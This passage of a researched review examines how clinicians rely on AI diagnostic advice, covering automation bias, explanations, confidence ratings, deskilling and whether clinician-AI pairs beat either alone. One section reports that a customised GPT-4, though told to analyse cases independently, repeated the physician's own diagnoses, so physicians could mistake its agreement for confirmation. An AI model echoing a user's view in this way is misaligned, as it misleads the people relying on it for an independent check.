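Later experiments mostly show that explanations make people follow advice more, including bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their decisions still improved slightly, because they also followed more of the right advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong, but less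 likely to keep a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding a map of the areas that had influenced the model raised it only to 88.5.

Language models can provide explanations in words, which might work better than a coloured map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone and the others had help from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.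 The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors.

The radiologists' behaviour does little to support that conclusion. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they adopted the diagnosis in 30.4 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain output. But GPT-4 was right more often with step-by-step reasoning, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75 per cent without it. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all the formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though it did in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The worst format was a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw the list adopted its top diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases where it was wrong, perhaps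 because a list looks as if somebody has already considered the alternatives.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that these results are disappointing because explanations seldom let people verify the answer. A map that highlights the opacity on the man's chest X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, but she had already seen it, and the map doesn't help her judge whether 8 per cent is the right probability of cancer. If the system wrote "the same opacity appears on the X-ray from ten years ago" and displayed that film, she could check the claim in seconds. Explanations like this, which are more about the patient's case than about the model, are probably the kind worth having.

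### Displayed confidence, delay, training and feedback

A follow-up to Qazi's trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more success by telling physicians how far to trust each recommendation. Seventy-two physicians with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with serious errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its accuracy for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

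The traffic lights were based on the average rating of three language models from different families, so the physicians who saw them had the benefit of three more ratings but did not become better at spotting errors themselves. This is a good way to protect patients, but it may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, and another model can easily detect a mistake that it would not have made. Models tend to share the mistakes they make naturally, as Steyvers and colleagues found for networks that classify images, and the light will then be green when it should be red.

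Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for instance by making them wait for it or give their own answer first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of reliance and lists cognitive forcing among the few interventions that helped. However, 20 of the studies used lay people, who often had no stake in the task. Recording a diagnosis first also makes the two measures of reliance possible, and it looked better to Bernstein's mock jurors. Gaube and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which doctors see the advice only if they ask for it, but Qazi's physicians had that choice and the model's errors still harmed their performance.

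Requiring doctors to judge the system's advice may not help, because a doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis is poorly placed to tell whether the system's is right. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a study of 20 physicians in Japan, half of the physicians also had to assess whether to trust the system's output. They got 41.5 per cent of the cases right and the others 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Their assessments were correct only 61.5 per cent of the time. They got 54.5 per cent of the diagnoses right when their assessment was correct and 20.8 per cent when it was wrong.

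Qazi's result also shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, but every participant had received it, so we can't tell whether the 14-point fall would have been larger without it.

Vinas's physicians received feedback on the outcome after every patient and learned little from it, but they had to keep the tally in their heads. A hospital could keep it for them. It could show each radiologist how often she had corrected an error after right advice and how often she had given up a right answer after wrong advice, along with the films. But this would take many cases. If the model is wrong for 5 per cent of patients and the radiologist is initially right about half of those, she needs 800 patients to collect 20 cases for measuring her relative self-reliance. Even then, a result of 12 out of 20 has a margin of error of about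 21 percentage points. Hospitals could measure a department this way more easily than a single doctor.

### Whether the ability to check lasts

All these remedies assume that the clinician can still reach the right answer without the model. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology that this ability may decline within months. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Before the centres began using AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of patients examined without AI.

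Critics objected that the study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. For example, the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with the AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4. Loss of skill can't easily explain that, unless the doctors had declined by more than the AI could make up for. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could lower detection both with and without the AI.

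Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to seeing a box around each polyp may stop searching the edges of the screen, but could start again if they knew the boxes were off for good. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI for several months and others to keep using it, then compare the two groups on days when both had it switched off. If the fall came from habit, the doctors working without AI should recover within weeks.

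In the Leeds trial, the surgeons' improvement faded once the computer's feedback stopped, and they went back towards where they had started. The Polish doctors, if the result is real, ended up worse than they were before using such a system. Only the Polish result is a reason to have doctors work without the model some of the time, while the Leeds result is a reason to keep the feedback going.

A hospital that tracks only the two measures of reliance could miss a loss of skill, because relative self-reliance is calculated only from cases that the clinician got right at first. Suppose the radiologist who kept 12 of her 20 right answers becomes less skilled, so that she is right at first in only 10 of those cases and keeps 6 of those right answers. Her relative self-reliance is still 0.60, but she now protects half as many patients from the model's errors. To detect the decline, the hospital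 has to record her first answers and check whether they are getting worse.

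## Whether clinicians working with AI do better than either alone

A model can help a clinician overall even if she sometimes follows its wrong advice, provided that it corrects more of her errors than it causes. People reporting such gains often confuse two questions: whether clinicians do better with a model than without it, and whether a clinician and a model together do better than the better of the two alone. Researchers call the second kind of gain synergy.

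Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which an AI's help made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. Participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent when they saw the AI's predictions. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, so they would have done better still by copying its answers. With the same set-up, participants who identified birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time on their own and 90 per cent with the AI. The AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, so participants with the AI did better than either alone.

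If the law requires a doctor to decide every case, a hospital needs to know only whether a model helps its doctors diagnose better. To decide whose judgement should prevail, it also needs to know how well the model diagnoses alone, which many studies don't report.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

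The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Some of the pattern would appear even if this were not true, because a more accurate model is harder to improve on.

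The JAMA essay on autonomous AI uses these losses to argue that doctors should not correct a model that is better than they are. But in more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. The losses are therefore evidence against using a strong model as an adviser, but they provide little evidence about delegation or about combining probabilities with a formula.

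Only some of the 106 experiments were medical; Medical Economics puts the number at 20 or more. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The results also varied far more than chance can explain, so the average poorly predicts the result at any one hospital. The comparison is also slightly biased against synergy. If a person and a model are equally good, one of them will score higher in a given experiment by luck, and the pair then has to beat that higher score.

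Experiments with newer AI show the same overall pattern. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers across all fields. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Hardly any of the studies had been in the 2024 analysis, so this is close to an independent replication, although the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Only 54 of the 451 experiments that compared people with and without AI also tested the AI alone.

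In a 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, Hindustan Times reports. According to Medical Economics, the teams did not outperform AI alone. The finding that fewer than half beat both doesn't mean that pairing a clinician with a model usually does harm, because if every team were as good as its better member, chance would put only about half of the teams ahead of that member.

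### Where a pair's gains and losses come from

Campagner and colleagues derive the conditions for synergy from what happens when the clinician and the model disagree. Suppose the clinician answers first, sees the model's answer, and then chooses between the two, keeping her own whenever the model agrees. As in the break-even calculation for a doctor who reviews a model's results, the pair then beats the model only if she rightly rejects its answers more often than she wrongly rejects them. The pair beats the clinician alone only if she rightly switches to the model's answer more often than she wrongly switches. When the model is more accurate than the clinician, beating it means beating both, so synergy depends only on her rejections. Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions against seven sets of clinical data, some with real models and some with simulated ones. The last two columns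 of the table give the number of times clinicians rejected the model's answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Together | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
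| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians working with AI did better than either alone in three tasks, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly better than the model alone. That matches the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments. The spinal result is the most impressive but the least certain, since it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays.

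Judging by Campagner and colleagues' counts, the pairs in the four failures fell short of the model mainly because clinicians gave its right answers too little weight, as the 227 radiologists did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. On the knee scans, the clinician was wrong at first and the model was right in 284 answers, and the clinician kept the wrong answer in 238 of them. In each of the four failures, clinicians kept between 59 and 84 per cent of such wrong answers, compared with 19 per cent for the spinal fractures and 23 per cent for the growths in the large bowel. Campagner and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, calling the failures a "dominance trap" in which a strong model makes clinicians less inclined to correct it.

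### Three trials of language models

A clinician using a language model also has to decide what to ask it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, based on real patients and never made public. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, an estimated 16 points above the physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

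These scores include points for reasoning, so they are not the share of correct diagnoses. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Twelve of the 19 available points were for the findings for and against. This rewards thoroughness, and a language model can easily produce a thorough answer. The researchers had also refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had to write their own. GPT-4's score comes from only 18 answers, three for each case.

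The trial is good evidence that just having access to GPT-4 did little to improve physicians' diagnoses. We can't tell from it how often they rejected good advice and how often they got none because of how they asked.

Some of the same researchers then designed a system that depends less on how the physician prompts it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians worked on the same six cases. Each pasted the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4, which analysed it, compared its analysis with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis before answering and 43 to answer before seeing it.

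| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing it, final answers | 82% |
| The same physicians, first answers | 75% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90 per cent for the AI alone.) Both ways of using the AI improved on the physicians' unaided answers. However, the 75 per cent doesn't come from a separate group, and physicians who answered first got a second look at each case, which might have improved some answers even without AI.

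Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's, but the AI's score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The trial gives no evidence that clinicians working with AI do better than either alone.

The two groups' overall scores did not clearly differ. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's advice first did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16). The AI's advice was mostly good, so being swayed by it usually helped. This seems to count against making clinicians commit to an answer first, but only when the advice is this reliable. Qazi's trial, in which physicians received advice containing serious errors, shows that the same readiness to follow advice hurts performance when the advice is bad.

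The AI was swayed by the physician's answer too, even though it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering that answer. In a sample of 29 cases in which it had received the answer, its "independent" analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent in 29 matching cases in which it had not seen a physician's answer.

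A physician may therefore mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation when it is only repeating her opinion. Since telling the model to ignore her answer did not work, the software should run the model on the case before sending it her answer.

Everett and colleagues attribute the gain over Goh's trial to their system's design, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. That is plausible, but the trials were about a year apart, and the physicians differed. In Goh's trial, 16 per cent had never used a language model, compared with 9 per cent in the later one.

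The third trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model system already on the market that received European clearance for medical use in 2025. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, the aim was to find out whether the system helps physicians identify rheumatic diseases better than conventional support does.

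MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Johannes Knitza and his colleagues. In it, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three published cases with or without the AI system Prof. Valmed. Their leading diagnosis was right in 33.3 per cent of cases with the system and 35.0 per cent without it. Prof. Valmed alone was also right in 33.3 per cent. Physicians with the system more often had the right answer among their three possible diagnoses (49.2 per cent against 39.2), but the difference was not significant.

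Since the system was no better than the physicians, copying it would not have made them more accurate. But they took an average of 94 seconds per case with it and 206 seconds without it, and the time saved could justify using it even if accuracy stays the same.

The trial also shows why a separate comparison group matters. The physicians who had Prof. Valmed were right in only 22 per cent of cases before consulting it. In a before-and-after study, the system would have appeared to raise their accuracy by 11 percentage points, but the other physicians did just as well with their usual resources.

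Physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy after they used the system. Their average confidence rose from 39 to 57 per cent and their accuracy from 22 to 33 per cent, so the gap grew from 17 to 24 points. With only three cases, these figures are not a reliable guide to rheumatology in general. A system that always solved one case and never the other two would also score 33.3 per cent.

In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled trials of clinicians working with large language models. In studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together, the combination did not always outperform the model. They call the evidence highly uncertain.

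### Real patients in Kenya

The best evidence from real patients, rather than written cases, comes from 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a system based on GPT-4o. It analysed the officer's notes during the consultation and gave advice automatically, including a red alert if something in the notes looked wrong or harmful. Officers could ignore the advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days.

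Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no difference.

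The raw figures slightly favour the officers without AI, while the adjusted figures favour those with it, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often in some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. Within individual clinics, the estimate favoured the AI group in 14 of 16.

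The trial's best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. A small benefit might well be worthwhile, because the AI cost about 4 US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

Better diagnoses might not have led to clearly better outcomes for several reasons. About 98 per cent of patients had no treatment failure even without the AI, which left little room for improvement. The experts judged the officers' notes, and a system that reads notes may improve them more than it improves care. Correct use of antibiotics and diagnoses of high blood pressure and malnutrition were no more common with the AI.

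Officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 per cent of the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the officer's response was justified only 28.4 per cent of the time.

An earlier study in the same network of clinics found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), those results depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the system. The later trial offered officers no extra incentive to follow the advice. No patient in the trial was treated by the AI alone, so it is unknown whether officers would have done better by following more of its advice.

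### What separates the successes from the failures

The clearest difference between pairs that did better than either partner alone and pairs that didn't was the partners' relative strength. Pairs did better mostly where the clinician was at least as good as the model and the two made different errors. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study in which groups that combined humans and AI diagnosed written cases most accurately, because humans and AI could often make up for each other's mistakes. Models improve quickly, though, so a hospital can't control for long how good its model is relative to its doctors.

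It has more control over how advice reaches the clinician. Physicians in Everett's trial pasted in the whole case, and AI Consult read the notes by itself, so clinicians in both trials reliably received advice based on the available record. Physicians in Goh's trial had to get advice by chatting with the model, and they gained the least, even though the model was far better than they were. Getting good advice to clinicians is not enough, as the Kenyan officers' response to red alerts shows.

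Dividing the work also seems to help. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI came closer to synergy, or achieved it, more often when they handled different parts of a task. The mammography trials fit this pattern, since a model's score determined how many radiologists read each examination. But *AutoAnalysis* tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work, and their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

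Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, the improvement over people working alone was larger when the AI explained its answers. This may simply be because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses all 74 papers behind the 2024 results and argues that the experiments paid too little attention to whether people could learn. However, feedback on outcomes did little to help Vinas's physicians.

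### Comparisons that no trial has made

None of these trials treated real patients in three groups, with decisions made by clinicians alone, by a model alone and by the two together. For serious illnesses, few ethics committees would allow a group that no clinician oversees. But the Kenyan researchers could have run AI Consult silently for the officers who didn't have it and asked experts to judge its diagnoses alongside the officers' own. That would show whether officers improved on the AI's diagnoses or made them worse, though not how patients fare under the AI alone.

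None of these studies compared different ways of sharing a decision, either. The language model trials tested only the adviser arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well delegation would work for their radiologists, but did not have anyone work under the rule. Testing the formula would require clinicians' probabilities from before they saw the model's. Physicians in the Prof. Valmed trial were asked for probabilities, so its data might allow a first attempt, but three cases are far too few to estimate the weights.

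The studies also lack a comparison with physicians who get a second opinion from a colleague. If two physicians who discuss a case improve as much as one physician with an AI, the gain comes from having a second opinion, not from anything particular to AI. The AI might still be the better choice because it is cheaper and always available.

The trials also tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. Goh and Everett used versions of GPT-4, and the Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o. If the pattern in the pooled experiments holds, a better model will help clinicians more, but they will find it harder to improve on what the model does alone.

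Much larger trials are needed to find out whether clinicians still add anything. Suppose clinicians using a model are right in 85 per cent of cases and the model alone is right in 87 per cent. A trial that assigned each patient to one or the other would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.
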